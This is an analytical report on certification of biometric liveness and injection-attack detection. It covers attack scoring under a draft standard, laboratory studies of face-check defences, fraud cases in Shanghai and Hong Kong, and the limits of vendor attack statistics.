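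Harder attacks score more points. An attack with 10 to 19 points is rated Basic, 20 to 29 Enhanced Basic, 30 to 39 Moderate/Substantial, and 40 or more High. An attack with fewer than 10 points has no rating, but products should still resist it. The laboratory can also mark a factor "not practical", which takes the whole attack off the scale. This mark is for attacks that only an organisation such as an intelligence agency could carry out.

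The two phases account for the help a laboratory gets, which might include the source code, error logs or a version of the product with the limit on attempts switched off. An outsider would need more time or inside knowledge to get as far, so the laboratory adds points for these advantages. Without such help, the laboratory might not find much in 25 person-days.

Several of the choices require judgement. Rating the attacker "proficient" instead of "expert" in both phases removes five points, enough to lower an attack's score from 41 to 36 and turn a pass at Substantial into a fail. According to Biometric Update, the French and German agencies have complained that current requirements leave room for interpretation, and these differences in interpretation can change a test's result.

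The setting also affects the score, because a remote operator watching the check adds five points. An attack that scored 42 with an operator would score 37 without one, so a bank that bought the product and ran it fully automatically would lose protection that the pass depended on. The bank would have to read the security target to learn the intended setting.

### The same attack after its tools have spread

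According to a note in the draft, an attack's level can change over time. In an invented example, a laboratory evaluates a product at Substantial level and gets past it with an attack. The attack takes more than 25 working days to discover and requires several kinds of expert, some restricted information and specialised equipment. A 25-day evaluation is too short for that much work, so the example assumes that the laboratory had developed most of the attack for an earlier client. Other people later publish tools and instructions, after which a proficient attacker with ordinary equipment and public information can prepare the attack in less than three days and repeat it in less than one.

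The table uses the draft's weights. In each cell the first number is for discovery and the second for exploitation.

| Factor | Range of points | At the test | After tools spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–10 and 0–10 | 10 + 8 | 2 + 3 |
| Expertise | 0–7 and 0–6 | 7 + 4 | 2 + 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0–6 and 0–5 | 2 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 0–6 and 0–10 | 2 + 4 | 0 + 0 |
| Access to the product | 0–4 and 0–4 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 |
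| Biometric source | 0–8 and 0–8 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Scrutiny | 0–2 and 0–3 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Total | | 23 + 18 = 41 | 6 + 7 = 13 |
| Level of attack | | High | Basic |

When the product is tested, the attack scores 41, so it doesn't count and the product passes. After the tools spread, the same attack scores 13. If the laboratory repeated the evaluation then, the unchanged product would fail at Substantial level by a wide margin.

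The product fails if the score drops by just two of those 28 points, from 41 to 39. That could happen if the restricted information became public, even if the attack still took the same tools, time and skill. A residual risk scored at 41 is therefore very different from one scored at 60, but the certificate would be the same.

The total can also overstate the difficulty for everyone after the first attacker. Someone who buys or downloads a finished attack doesn't repeat the discovery phase, which supplied 23 of the original 41 points. The laboratory can lower the discovery score once the attack is public, but somebody has to ask it to score the attack again. The note in the draft sets no date for rescoring and makes nobody responsible for it.

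How common such cases are is unknown. Biometric Update reported in June 2025 that Unissey had a Substantial certificate, but nothing suggests that its product has a weakness of this kind. Buyers can also ask for a High certificate, which Biometric Update reported that providers need for the "Extended" level of identity proofing under the European rules. Under the draft, an attack scoring 41 would fail a product at the High level, and the only known weaknesses that could remain after a pass are those marked "not practical". That greatly reduces the problem of known attacks becoming easier to carry out, although it doesn't help with attacks that the laboratory never found.

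### Does looking beyond the security target help?

A defender of the draft can point out that a vendor can't make the test easy just by leaving a difficult threat out of the security target. At both Substantial and High levels, the laboratory must use some fakes and some injection methods that the security target doesn't list directly. Even in a Substantial evaluation, it must also try fakes ranging in difficulty from basic to high.

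The draft's requirement that laboratories test some unlisted attacks partly answers the worry about narrow scopes. It should also discourage vendors from building defences against a published list, which Audette expected them to do with FIDO's fakes. But the draft doesn't fix how many attacks must be unlisted, so one laboratory might include a single extra fake where another includes eight. Laboratories can add only attacks they know about at the time, so an attack that nobody has described will be missing from both the security target and the laboratory's additions. The rule also has no effect on an attack that a laboratory finds but scores as too difficult to count.

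David Yambay of iBeta makes a different argument for the method. He told Biometric Update, in a post that iBeta sponsored, that scoring makes it "a little bit future proof" because the points for expertise or access can come down as technology advances. He is right about the method. A fixed list of attacks would need a new edition whenever an attack became easier, while a laboratory using scores can keep the same rules and give the attack a lower score when it evaluates the next product. However, products that passed earlier keep their certificates unless someone reopens them.

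### How often would laboratories have to retest?

Retesting would catch the attack that has become easier. In a talk for the European Association for Biometrics, reported by Biometric Update, Allgrove said that the assurance from an injection evaluation fades as threats develop, so laboratories need to repeat the tests regularly. He also wants the tests to reflect real attacks and go beyond a review of documents. Repeat tests would bring his company more work, but his argument doesn't depend on his word, because any score based on time, skill and equipment goes out of date if attacks come to need less time, less skill or cheaper equipment.

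European law already sets a retest interval for a related check. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) requires an accredited laboratory or a national authority to test certain measures for validating physical identity documents by 19 August 2027, and every two years after that. The clause does not cover injected faces, but its two-year interval is useful to apply to the example.

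Suppose the score falls steadily from 41 to 13 over two years. It would reach the pass mark of 39 after about seven weeks. A laboratory that retested after two years would find the problem, but the product would already have been below the pass mark for more than 22 months. With yearly retests, it would have been below for more than ten months. To catch the change as it happened, the laboratory would have to retest every seven weeks. At 25 person-days per test, that is about 175 person-days a year for one product. Few vendors would pay for that, and laboratories would soon run out of staff.

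A score that started at 60 and fell at the same rate would reach 39 after 18 months, so a single test interval for all products makes little sense. A laboratory could instead set the date of the next test by how close the score for the easiest residual risk was to the pass mark. Its report already includes that score.

Real scores probably don't fall steadily, though. The release of one tool could lower a score by many points in a day, and if that happened the day after a retest, the product would stay exposed until the next one. If such releases came at random times, the average wait for a retest would be one year with a two-year interval and three months with a six-month interval. The product would also stay exposed while the vendor fixed the weakness and got customers to update, so no fixed interval would remove the exposure altogether.

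The evidence behind a certificate may also be older than the certificate. *What is the ETSI TS 119 461 standard?*, a guide from the French certification body LSTI, explains that LSTI's auditors rely on results from a specialised laboratory and don't carry out biometric tests themselves. If the laboratory finished its tests eight months before the audit, the results could be 32 months old by the end of a two-year cycle counted from the audit.

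A laboratory doesn't need a full retest for a known residual risk, because it has already shown that the attack works on that version of the product. If the product hasn't changed, the laboratory can reassess how much time, skill and equipment the attack takes and add up the points again, perhaps in an afternoon. It could do this every month, or whenever a relevant tool appeared, and keep full retests for product updates and untried attacks.

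Rescoring this way would take little work, but someone has to notice that the attack has become easier. The laboratory knows which attack worked but may not follow events after the project ends. The vendor has the report and may see signs of attacks on its customers, but it has little commercial reason to volunteer that its product would now fail. The bank has the most direct interest in finding out but may never have seen the report.

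## Laboratory attacks on liveness detection

The earlier example of a product that let through 1% of presentation attacks and 60% of injection attacks used invented rates, because measured rates are scarce. Carta lists his own papers on injection going back to 2021, but the fullest figures come from a 2024 study of academic models. There is less evidence on commercial products.

### Demonstrations in 2022 and 2023

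According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026), Carta and three colleagues showed in 2022 that someone who controls an Android phone can replace its live camera images with recorded or synthetic video during a remote identity check. French researchers quoted in Biometric Update's *Highly scalable biometric injection spoof attacks on the way* considered web browsers even more vulnerable than phones.

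The same year, Li and colleagues tested commercial liveness services in *Seeing Is Living?*, a USENIX Security paper. Li's team injected face-swapped video into these products, according to *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). Rantahalvari and colleagues add that a single photograph could be enough to make an animated face that got past representative products. They also mention that independent red teams, who attack systems to test them, later reported similar findings about commercial identity-checking companies.

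These summaries give no attempt counts or success rates, don't state whether any of the products held a PAD certificate, and don't compare injection with presentation attacks on the same products. They support the claim that injection got past some commercial liveness checks, but not a claim about how often.

A 2023 conference paper by Carta and five colleagues argued that injected video can trouble even the most advanced PAD systems. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the paper identified three layers of protection: PAD, a check for false cameras, and ordinary IT security. The 2023 paper mentioned the false-camera check as part of the French vendor Unissey's system but didn't explain how it worked. Biometric Update reported that Carta's laboratory, CLR Labs, later carried out the evaluation for Unissey's injection certificate. This is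 a commercial link between Carta and a vendor whose system the paper discussed, though it doesn't make the 2023 findings wrong.

### The same selfie, sent twice

Xu and colleagues work for Amazon's cloud business, which sells face analysis services. They tested three published academic PAD models, each of which judges a single image. None was a certified product. The test images came from OULU-NPU, a public collection of 4,950 videos of genuine users and fakes, filmed with six mobile devices. The fakes were made with two printers and two screens.

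To simulate an injected replay, the researchers sent genuine images to each model twice and counted the second submission as an attack.

| Model | Genuine images rejected | Prints and screens accepted | Replayed images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDCN | 6.4% | 11.2% | 93.6% |
| MDFAS | 1.4% | 4.2% | 98.9% |
| SAFAS | 6.9% | 15.1% | 93.1% |

The test set-up guarantees the striking results in the last column. A model that looks at one image and keeps no record of earlier ones gives the same image the same score every time, so it accepts a replay whenever it accepted the original. The replay figure must therefore equal 100% minus the share of genuine images rejected. For MDFAS that gives 98.6%, so the published 98.9% is probably an error. MDFAS was the best of the three at detecting prints and screens, but it did worst on replays because it rejected the fewest genuine images.

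The experiment therefore shows a limit of single-image detection that better training can't remove. It is a poor guide to commercial products, which may do more than judge one image. A product could compare each new image with earlier ones or ask the user for an unpredictable movement, and either check would stop an exact copy. However, Xu and colleagues warn that real-time deepfakes can imitate such movements. They also fed the images straight to the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could get them past an app's other defences.

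### Deepfakes from an unfamiliar source

The results of the deepfake tests were less predictable. Xu and colleagues trained one model on presentation attacks, another on deepfakes and a third on both, all with the same underlying network. They tested all three on the OULU-NPU fakes and on face swaps from DeeperForensics, which none of the models had trained on.

| Training data | OULU-NPU: fakes accepted | OULU-NPU: genuine rejected | Face swaps accepted | Genuine rejected in the same test |
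|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation attacks | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.7% | 5.6% |
| Deepfakes | 38.3% | 48.3% | 13.3% | 79.5% |
| Both | 0.6% | 2.8% | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The model trained on presentation attacks was nearly perfect on prints and screens but nearly useless on the face swaps. The model trained on both kinds of attack accepted only 1.9% of deepfakes from the collection it had trained on, but almost all of the unfamiliar ones. The model trained only on deepfakes accepted 13.3% of the unfamiliar ones, but it also rejected four out of five genuine faces. If the two kinds of error count equally, all three models were close to guessing on the new face swaps.

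Dedicated deepfake detectors have the same weakness. In the published results that Xu and colleagues reviewed, detectors typically scored above 99% (guessing scores 50%) on forgeries like those in their training data, but often only in the 70s or 80s on other forgeries.

However, the collections also differ in their footage. OULU-NPU consists of videos from the front cameras of phones and similar devices, while the deepfake collections use other sources. On FaceForensics, another deepfake collection, the model trained on presentation attacks accepted 31.3% of the fakes and rejected 65.7% of the genuine faces. Deepfakes can't explain the errors on genuine faces, so the unfamiliar footage probably caused some of the errors.

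Xu and colleagues also altered images of prints and screens to make the models accept them, using changes too small for a person to notice. Which model was safer depended on what the attacker knew about it. With full access to the model and ten queries, they got every altered image past SAFAS and 41% past CDCN. When they could see only the model's scores, they got 23% past SAFAS and 62% past CDCN after 1,000 queries.

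A bank can't infer from a good PAD result that a product will resist injection. One model that stops photographs but accepts injected face swaps is enough to show this, even if the model was only used in university research. But the experiments don't provide a failure rate for certified products, whose makers train on private data and usually add other defences, or show how often those products fail in use.

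### Commercial products against photos and masks

Commercial products differ widely even on the attacks that PAD is meant to stop. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested them at a facility in Maryland. An earlier test covered 21 systems, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. Fifteen were passive, meaning the user only has to face the camera. The others were active and required a movement or some other action.

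Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reported that DHS used 661 volunteers and tested the active systems on new samples but the passive ones on stored samples. Comparisons between the two groups therefore need care. Four systems stopped every attack. Another system had an error rate of 88% on screens and printouts, although the median was 2%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Results also varied by smartphone.

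In 2025 DHS held a new round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, with six active and twelve passive systems. It set a minimum threshold and a more ambitious goal for each measure. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that eight of the passive systems met the minimum threshold for limiting rejections of genuine users, but only one met the threshold for stopping attacks. That system, from the vendor Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three of the six active systems met the minimum threshold for stopping attacks. One of them stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, above the 5% limit.

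A single vendor's products can also have different weaknesses. Aware entered an active and a passive system in the rally, which had three groups of fakes, A, B and C. The company told Biometric Update for *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* that its active system stopped every fake in groups A and B, and its passive system stopped every fake in group C. Idemia Public Security announced that its system had caught every fake in the earlier DHS test. In the rally, its active system accepted 3.3% of fakes, more than a buyer would have expected from the earlier announcement alone, although the tests differed and the software may have changed.

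DHS published the results without product names. Vendors with good results then identified themselves, while the maker of the system with the 88% error rate had no reason to do so. Buyers therefore hear mostly about the successes. They also can't check whether the products that did badly held certificates or confirmation letters, so they can't judge how well those documents predict results in another laboratory.

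Anonymity also makes it hard to compare PAD results with injection results. NIST (2023) treated physical and digital attacks separately when it set the scope of its PAD report. Idemia is unusual in having public results for both. BixeLab reported in 2026 that an Idemia injection detector had blocked every attempt. But one vendor's success on both tests can't show that either result predicts the other, especially if different components detected the two kinds of attack.

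A laboratory could settle the question with a paired test. It would show fakes to the cameras of twenty certified products, inject the same fakes behind the cameras, and publish both success rates for each product by name. Using the same fakes would separate the effect of the entry point from that of the material, which Xu and colleagues could not do in their experiments. Existing certificates are a weak substitute, because one can't tell from two passes how the underlying success rates compare. Unissey, for example, obtained a certificate for PAD and later one for injection, according to Biometric Update's *Unissey first to receive injection attack detection certification*.

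### Detecting a false camera

Xu and colleagues think the best defence against replay would be for the camera hardware to sign its images. Hardware manufacturers, operating system providers, app developers and verification services would have to cooperate on this, and they had not done so by 2024. In the meantime, vendors look for indirect signs that images came from somewhere other than the camera.

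Kurmankhojayev and six colleagues at Verigram, a vendor in Almaty, tried to detect virtual cameras, which are programs that appear to an app or browser as physical cameras. During a check in a web browser, their method requests changes to the picture size and frame rate, then records what the camera does and how long it takes, without analyzing the face. A physical camera usually needs time to adjust its hardware, whereas a virtual camera can often make the change faster or report a change it didn't make.

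The team used 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, and kept a fifth of them for the final test. When set to accept 10% of attacks, the detector rejected 14.6% of genuine users. It rejected 68.3% when set to accept 1%, and 91.7% when set to accept 0.1%. The last figure is very unreliable because the test included only about 562 attacks, and 0.1% of that is about half an attack.

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues describe the loosest setting as a balance between security and convenience. If a bank used this setting for 10,000 sign-ups, including 100 virtual-camera attacks, the detector would stop 90 attacks and reject about 1,445 genuine customers. Roughly 94% of the rejected sign-ups would be genuine. The bank could send flagged sign-ups to a human operator instead of refusing them, but it would need enough operators to handle about 15% of all sign-ups.

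The paper recommends combining the detector with liveness checks and other layers, which could catch attacks it missed, but false rejections would also accumulate. Suppose a second detector missed 10% of attacks, as the first did, and rejected 5% of genuine users. If the two made errors independently and either could reject a sign-up, only 1% of attacks would get through, but about 19% of genuine users would be rejected, which is above the 15% ceiling recommended in the draft injection standard.

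The data may also make the detector look better than it is. Linux computers accounted for 225 attacks and only nine genuine sessions, while about 96% of the Android sessions were genuine. Cameras respond differently on different systems, so the model could have partly learned to recognise the operating system. The team also used the videos and session data to label sessions as genuine or fake, so they could have mislabelled a convincing attack. However, the authors report noticeably better performance after training on a larger dataset, though they give no figures.

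The study's main gap as an injection evaluation is its choice of attacks. It covers one injection method, only in browsers, and the upper two levels of the draft standard require more than one method. It leaves out attacks that replace genuine images after a real camera has captured them. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could falsify the camera data their detector relies on, but consider this unlikely to be worth the effort. It could become worthwhile if someone automated the work.

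### Does the phone move like a phone in someone's hand?

Rantahalvari and colleagues looked for evidence in the phone's movement rather than in the video. People taking a selfie usually raise the phone towards vertical, hold it fairly still for about a second after the picture and then tilt it back. A phone lying on a table doesn't produce this pattern, even if the face in the video looks perfect. All four researchers work for Candour, a Finnish company, and two also belong to the University of Oulu.

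The team recorded 375 genuine selfies by 30 people, all of them seated and using the same model of phone. It trained its detectors on genuine recordings only and tested them with 35 stand-ins for attacks. The detector with the lowest overall error rate rejected 2.4% of genuine selfies and produced these results:

| Stand-in for an attack | Recordings | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Phone on a table or mount, filming a screen | 6 | 0 |
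| Phone in the hand, filming a screen | 11 | 2 |
| Genuine selfie with the capture time shifted | 18 | 14 |

Rantahalvari and colleagues report an overall acceptance rate of 32%, the average of the three rates. Counting every recording equally gives 16 out of 35, or 46%. Neither figure predicts performance against criminals, who won't choose their methods in these proportions. The perfect result for stationary phones rests on six recordings. Even if those were independent, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 39%.

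None of the 35 recordings involved an injection. Filming a screen is a presentation attack, and the shifted selfies only imitate the timing mismatch that a real-time deepfake or an injected video might cause. Rantahalvari and colleagues acknowledge this and present motion as supporting evidence to use alongside face matching and PAD.

They also exclude an attacker who holds the phone normally while software replaces the video, because the phone's motion would be real. In 2022, Carta and his colleagues demonstrated an attack on a phone under the attacker's control that could be carried out this way.

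## Injection attacks recorded in use

The clearest public case of injection against a working service comes from Shanghai. Prosecutors in the city's Hongkou District charged a group that had issued false tax invoices worth more than 500 million yuan. The group needed shell companies to issue them, and registering a company meant passing a face check on a government platform. *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*, Lan's report for the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, describes how the group bought strangers' portraits and identity details for 30 yuan a set and turned the portraits into videos of people nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. According to one suspect, the phone's camera never started during the check, and the platform received the prepared video instead. This places the attack after the camera, at point 2 on the IBM map.

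The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* puts the invoices at US$76.2 million. It also reports that, according to a notice prosecutors posted in January 2021, two defendants, Wu and Zhou, had been operating since 2018. The face-check fraud could therefore have gone on for up to three years, though it may have started later than the rest of the business. Yuan (2021), writing in a Shanghai newspaper, reports that the invoice investigation uncovered the face-check fraud. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the platform flagged it.

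A court jailed two people and fined them up to 70,000 yuan, according to Shine's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*. The invoices had a face value of 500 million yuan, so the tax lost must have been smaller. The group charged between 25 and 300 yuan (at most about US$46) to get a customer past a face check, and claimed to have beaten apps for payments, security and shopping as well as government services.

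It is not publicly known whether the platform held a PAD certificate, and even a valid one would not have covered this attack. The case shows that injection worked against a live government service, but not that anyone wrongly relied on a certificate. It was already public two years before ISO and IEC issued the 2023 editions of their PAD standard.

### Face-check fraud in Hong Kong

Police in Hong Kong have described several similar frauds, but it is harder to tell how the fakes entered the system. The Standard reported that between September 2022 and July 2023, a syndicate used identity cards stolen from at least eight people to open 54 bank accounts. It also made up to 90 loan applications to 20 banks and finance companies. Four succeeded, totaling HK$200,000. According to SCMP, at least 20 of the applications used face-swapping software against the lenders' face checks. A face swap can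 be shown to the camera or injected into the data stream, so these applications may or may not have involved injection.

The next case probably depended on the identity document. SCMP's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos* (2025) reports 22 arrests over a scheme that ran from September 2024 to April 2025. Police said the group had used AI to blend its members' features with the photos on other people's identity cards. The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22* adds that the group sent 23 applications to seven banks and payment platforms and opened 19 accounts, a success rate of 83%. About HK$190 million went through 18 dummy accounts. A member whose features were already on the altered card could have taken a genuine selfie. PAD and IAD would both have correctly accepted the face, and the bank would still have opened an account for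 a fraudster.

In a third case, police arrested three men over a syndicate that allegedly used pre-recorded footage to get past digital banks' face checks. Mok reports in SCMP that the group is suspected of laundering HK$274 million between December 2024 and August 2025. Here again, the footage could have been played in front of the camera or injected into the data stream behind it.

It is not public whether any of the defeated Hong Kong systems held a PAD certificate. Of these four cases, only the one in Shanghai clearly involved injection, so counting every "deepfake" fraud in the news as an injection attack would overstate the number.

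### Where "five times more frequent" comes from

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives injection far more weight than these cases suggest. Its January 2022 report on remote identity checks concentrated on presentation attacks, although a workshop held during the report's preparation had already discussed deepfake video injection, according to ENISA's *Remote Identity Proofing*. ENISA's *Remote ID Proofing Good Practices* (2024) called deepfake injection the predominant type of attack and said criminals used presentation attacks far less.

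ENISA based its report on published research, two surveys and interviews with vendors, laboratories and national authorities. Survey respondents ranked deepfake presentation attacks and injection attacks as the two hardest kinds to mitigate. This ranking is good evidence of specialists' concerns but weaker evidence of what criminals have done. The report's annex of real examples, from a qualified trust service provider, contains only two attempted attacks, both presentation attacks.

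The most quoted figure in ENISA's report is that injection attacks were about five times as frequent as presentation attacks in 2022. A margin note credits this figure to monitoring by iProov, a face verification vendor. In October 2022, iProov's chief executive, Andrew Bud, had put the ratio at six, according to Biometric Update. iProov (2022) put it at five in slides prepared for British parliamentarians. Bird (2023) also gave five in *Identifying, Defending and Protecting Against Emerging Threats to Biometric Face Verification*, an iProov presentation to another EU agency, but limited the figure to attacks on the web, a limit that ENISA left out.

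The figure is a vendor's count of attacks on its own customers. Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* later quotes Victor Mendez, marketing chief of the identity company Verifyo, who attributes it to the EU agency ENISA and treats it as a finding about the whole industry.

Even an accurate ratio of attempts would be a poor measure of how many criminals use each method. Bird describes automated bursts of hundreds or thousands of injections. If one person sends 500 injections and 100 people each try a mask once, injections outnumber presentation attacks by five to one, even though 100 of the 101 attackers used masks.

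### What the growth figures count

iProov also publishes most of the growth figures that appear in articles and slides about injection. The table gives one from each of four years. The first is from Bird and the second from iProov's *704% increase in face swap attacks reported as use of deepfakes skyrockets* (2024). Vigliarolo (2025) took the third from iProov's threat report for an article in The Register, and the last is from iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026).

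| Rise in injection attacks | Where | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|
| 149% | Mobile web, Android and iOS | Second half of 2022 with first half |
| 255% | Mobile web | Second half of 2023 with first half |
| 783% | Mobile web apps | 2024 with 2023 |
| 1,151% | iOS devices | Second half of 2025 with second half of 2024 |

These figures cover different platforms and periods, so multiplying them together does not give a trend. People who repeat the figures also tend to leave out their limits. Carta's slides, for example, present the 783% figure as the rise in all injection attacks. *Crime-as-a-Service Networks Drive Explosive Surge in Digital Injection Attacks* (2025), iProov's press release for the same threat report, omits that figure and instead gives rises of 2,665% for one kind of virtual-camera attack and 300% for face swaps.

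A rise of 783% means 8.83 times as many detected attacks, which could be an increase from 10 to 88 or from 10,000 to 88,300. Part of it could come from new customers, since a vendor that handles twice as many checks will see more attacks even if the risk per check stays the same. Better detection can also raise the count. In an extreme case that the percentage alone can't rule out, iProov could have detected 10% of injections in 2023 and 88.3% in 2024, which would raise its count by 783% with the same number of attempts.

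Alongside the 1,151% figure, iProov reports a rise of only 14% in the first half of 2025 and 741% for the whole year. If all three figures refer to iOS and compare each period with the same one a year earlier, they fit 36 attacks in the first half of 2024 and 64 in the second, followed by 41 and 801 in 2025. They would also fit a thousand times as many attacks in each period. A low starting number is plausible, because Chris Allgrove of Ingenium told an industry webinar reported by Biometric Update that most injection attacks target Android. iProov's wording also doesn't make clear whether the 741% refers to iOS. The Paypers (2026) took it that way, while Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attack surge spreads to iOS* (2026) called it the overall increase.

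The few absolute counts of attacks don't show what share of sign-ups was under attack, because they come without the number of checks in the same period. Biometric Update's *Exponential hacking of biometric authentication reveals some defenses already overwhelmed* reports that iProov was detecting up to 200 injection attacks a day, or about 6,000 a month at most. iProov later counted 50,000 to 100,000 "indiscriminate" attacks a month across 2022 and 2023, according to FF News. The later count is at least eight times as large, presumably because it includes other kinds of attack.

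iProov's *Threat Intelligence Report 2025* (2025) advises buyers to ask vendors which of "115,000 known attack combinations" they have tested. The report lists 127 face-swap tools, 91 virtual cameras and 10 emulators (programs that imitate a phone), and 127 × 91 × 10 is 115,570. The figure counts every possible combination of these tools, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack.

Other vendors' figures have similar problems. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports the identity company Shufti's figure of a 495% rise, but this is a projection and covers forged documents as well as faces. Entrust's *Deepfake Attacks Strike Every Five Minutes* at least gives a frequency, equal to about 105,000 attacks in 2024, but the count includes more than injection attacks. The same release presents a growth figure properly, reporting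 that fraud attempts at cryptocurrency platforms rose by 50%, from 6.4% to 9.5%, which lets readers check the calculation and judge the scale.

iProov's telemetry is reasonable evidence that criminals attempt injection on every major platform. The direction of the trend is also believable, because Allgrove and the specialists ENISA consulted describe the same growth. However, they have commercial interests too, and some may have been influenced by iProov's figures. The size of the increase remains unknown. iProov's 2025 press release criticises "static, point-in-time security measures", and the company sells continuous monitoring as the alternative.

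### A successful injection looks like a customer

Telemetry counts only the attacks that a system detects. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a month and a vendor detects 90% of them, so it records 900 attacks and 100 get through. The criminals then switch to a better forgery, and detection falls to 40%. The vendor now records 400 attacks and 600 get through. Its monthly report shows a 56% fall in attacks, although the number that succeed has risen sixfold.

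iProov acknowledges this problem under the name "Low Attack Rate Paradox". It warns that a sudden drop in attacks may mean excellent defences or intruders whom nobody has noticed. The warning is correct, but it also lets a vendor present both a rise and a fall as a reason to buy monitoring. A bank needs some other way to find out how many attacks succeeded.

A bank's own records don't help much in detecting a successful attack, because they show only a normal approval. Banks also have little to check a face against. Francis Fong, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, told SCMP that banks there have no way to verify the faces of all residents. He said a fake card and a fake name can pass an electronic check if they match. ENISA found a similar gap in Europe, where private providers mostly can't consult national identity registries.

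The people whose identities criminals use may not notice either. Someone whose portrait sold for 30 yuan in Shanghai had no reason to check whether a company existed in their name. In the case Mok reported, the syndicate allegedly recruited people from mainland China to open accounts, and willing participants have no reason to complain to the bank. Laundering money through an account also leaves no unpaid loan to prompt an inquiry, so the account can stay open until police trace the money.

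A bank that discovers an injection attack has reasons to keep quiet. Publicity could show other criminals where to attack, frighten customers and bring questions from the regulator, and the vendor could lose contracts. ENISA kept its survey information confidential, and Lan's article doesn't name the business-licence app whose face check the Shanghai group also defeated. It is impossible to tell from public records how many cases firms have concealed.

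Monitoring can still work, but it has to examine approvals as well as blocked attempts. When police or a lender confirm a fraud, the bank can review the original sign-up and look for others like it. It can also run newer detectors on old sessions, if privacy rules let it keep the images. Both methods find attacks late, and the first finds only those that led to a crime somebody noticed.

Random checks of approved customers would be quicker. If one approval in 1,000 were fraudulent, a bank would have to recheck about 3,000 approvals to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fraud. ENISA doubts that human operators will keep up with synthetic faces, so watching the same video again would not be enough. The chip in the customer's identity document would be better evidence, but some EU countries don't let private companies read it. According to ENISA, the European Banking Authority's guidelines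 already call for continued monitoring of remote sign-up systems, through methods such as sample testing and manual reviews.

ENISA also recommends regular penetration tests and rewards for researchers who find ways past a system. These avoid the counting problem because a tester who injects 50 fakes into a live service knows the total and can count how many were approved.

### What buyers believe about PAD certificates

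Mendez argues that most procurement scorecards include the question "do you have liveness?" but none about virtual cameras. If he is right, a vendor could answer every question truthfully and win the contract with no protection against injection. But this is his opinion, he doesn't say how many scorecards he has seen, and he works for a company that offers an alternative to camera checks. VU Security's account of mistaken tenders is similar evidence with the same weakness.

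ENISA's research comes closest to a survey, but it doesn't show whether people know that a PAD certificate leaves out injection attacks. Many of the people ENISA interviewed said the industry had no clear, widely adopted framework for deciding which presentation and injection tests a product needs. The interviewees were mostly specialists, and they could know that injection is dangerous without knowing that the certificate doesn't cover it.

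No published survey appears to have asked buyers what they think a PAD certificate covers, so it is unknown how many wrongly believe it covers injection attacks, although the exclusion itself is easy to document. Such a survey would be cheap to run. Researchers could show purchasing staff a real confirmation letter and ask whether the laboratory had tried to replace the camera's data. If half of the staff also saw the scope clause from ISO/IEC 30107, comparing the two groups' answers would show how much a clearer label helps.

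## Certified products that failed outside the test

Banks and governments have relied on certified smartcards, payment terminals and websites for decades, and researchers have found serious flaws in many of them. Few of these failures resemble the injection case, where certification left out the attack. More often, the laboratory missed a flaw in something it was supposed to test. A reader can tell from a certificate's documents whether its scope was narrow, but not whether the testing was weak.

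### A strong box with untested software

The closest match to injection is the IBM 4758, a device that banks plugged into a computer to store secret keys and control their use. According to *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012), it reached the highest level of FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. Layers of tamper-detecting mesh, hard resin, and sensors for temperature and X-rays protected it against being forced open. The evaluation covered the hardware and core software but left out IBM's key-management software, which was supposed to stop any single employee from extracting the most sensitive keys.

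In 2001 Mike Bond showed that one person could extract the keys from IBM's device using commands its software allowed, without touching the tamper protection. The certificate remained accurate because nobody had defeated the hardware. A PAD report likewise remains accurate after an injection attack. But the injection problem is harder to fix, because the maker of a PAD component has no control over a fraudster's phone, whereas IBM supplied both the device and its software.

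Murdoch and colleagues link this kind of failure to a warning in the Ware Report, a 1970 study for the US Department of Defense. The report advised caution about combining certified and uncertified parts, because tests might not show that the boundary between them was secure. It proposed certifying a product's design, then each installation, and then recertifying periodically. FIPS 140 and PAD confirmation letters cover only the design.

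### About 80 evaluations missed the same flaw

Secure elements are small chips that protect secret keys in bank cards, passports and login tokens. Many are certified under the Common Criteria, an international framework in which a laboratory tests a product against its security target and a government body issues the certificate. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) reported a flaw in chips from Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers. The time the chip took for one step in creating a digital signature depended on a secret number. With a few minutes' access to the chip, an attacker with specialist equipment and skills could record its electromagnetic signals, then work out the key later and make a working copy of a login token.

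The laboratories evaluated the flawed software library, so the scope was not the problem. They used the highest of five levels of vulnerability testing for most of the chips and the second highest for the rest.

Roche counts about 80 certification evaluations between 2010 and 2024. The paper's overview of chip families adds up to 77 certification reports and 27 maintenance reports, while the appendix entries add up to 83 and 27. Both certification totals are consistent with Roche's figure, which covers 19 chip models rather than a single product.

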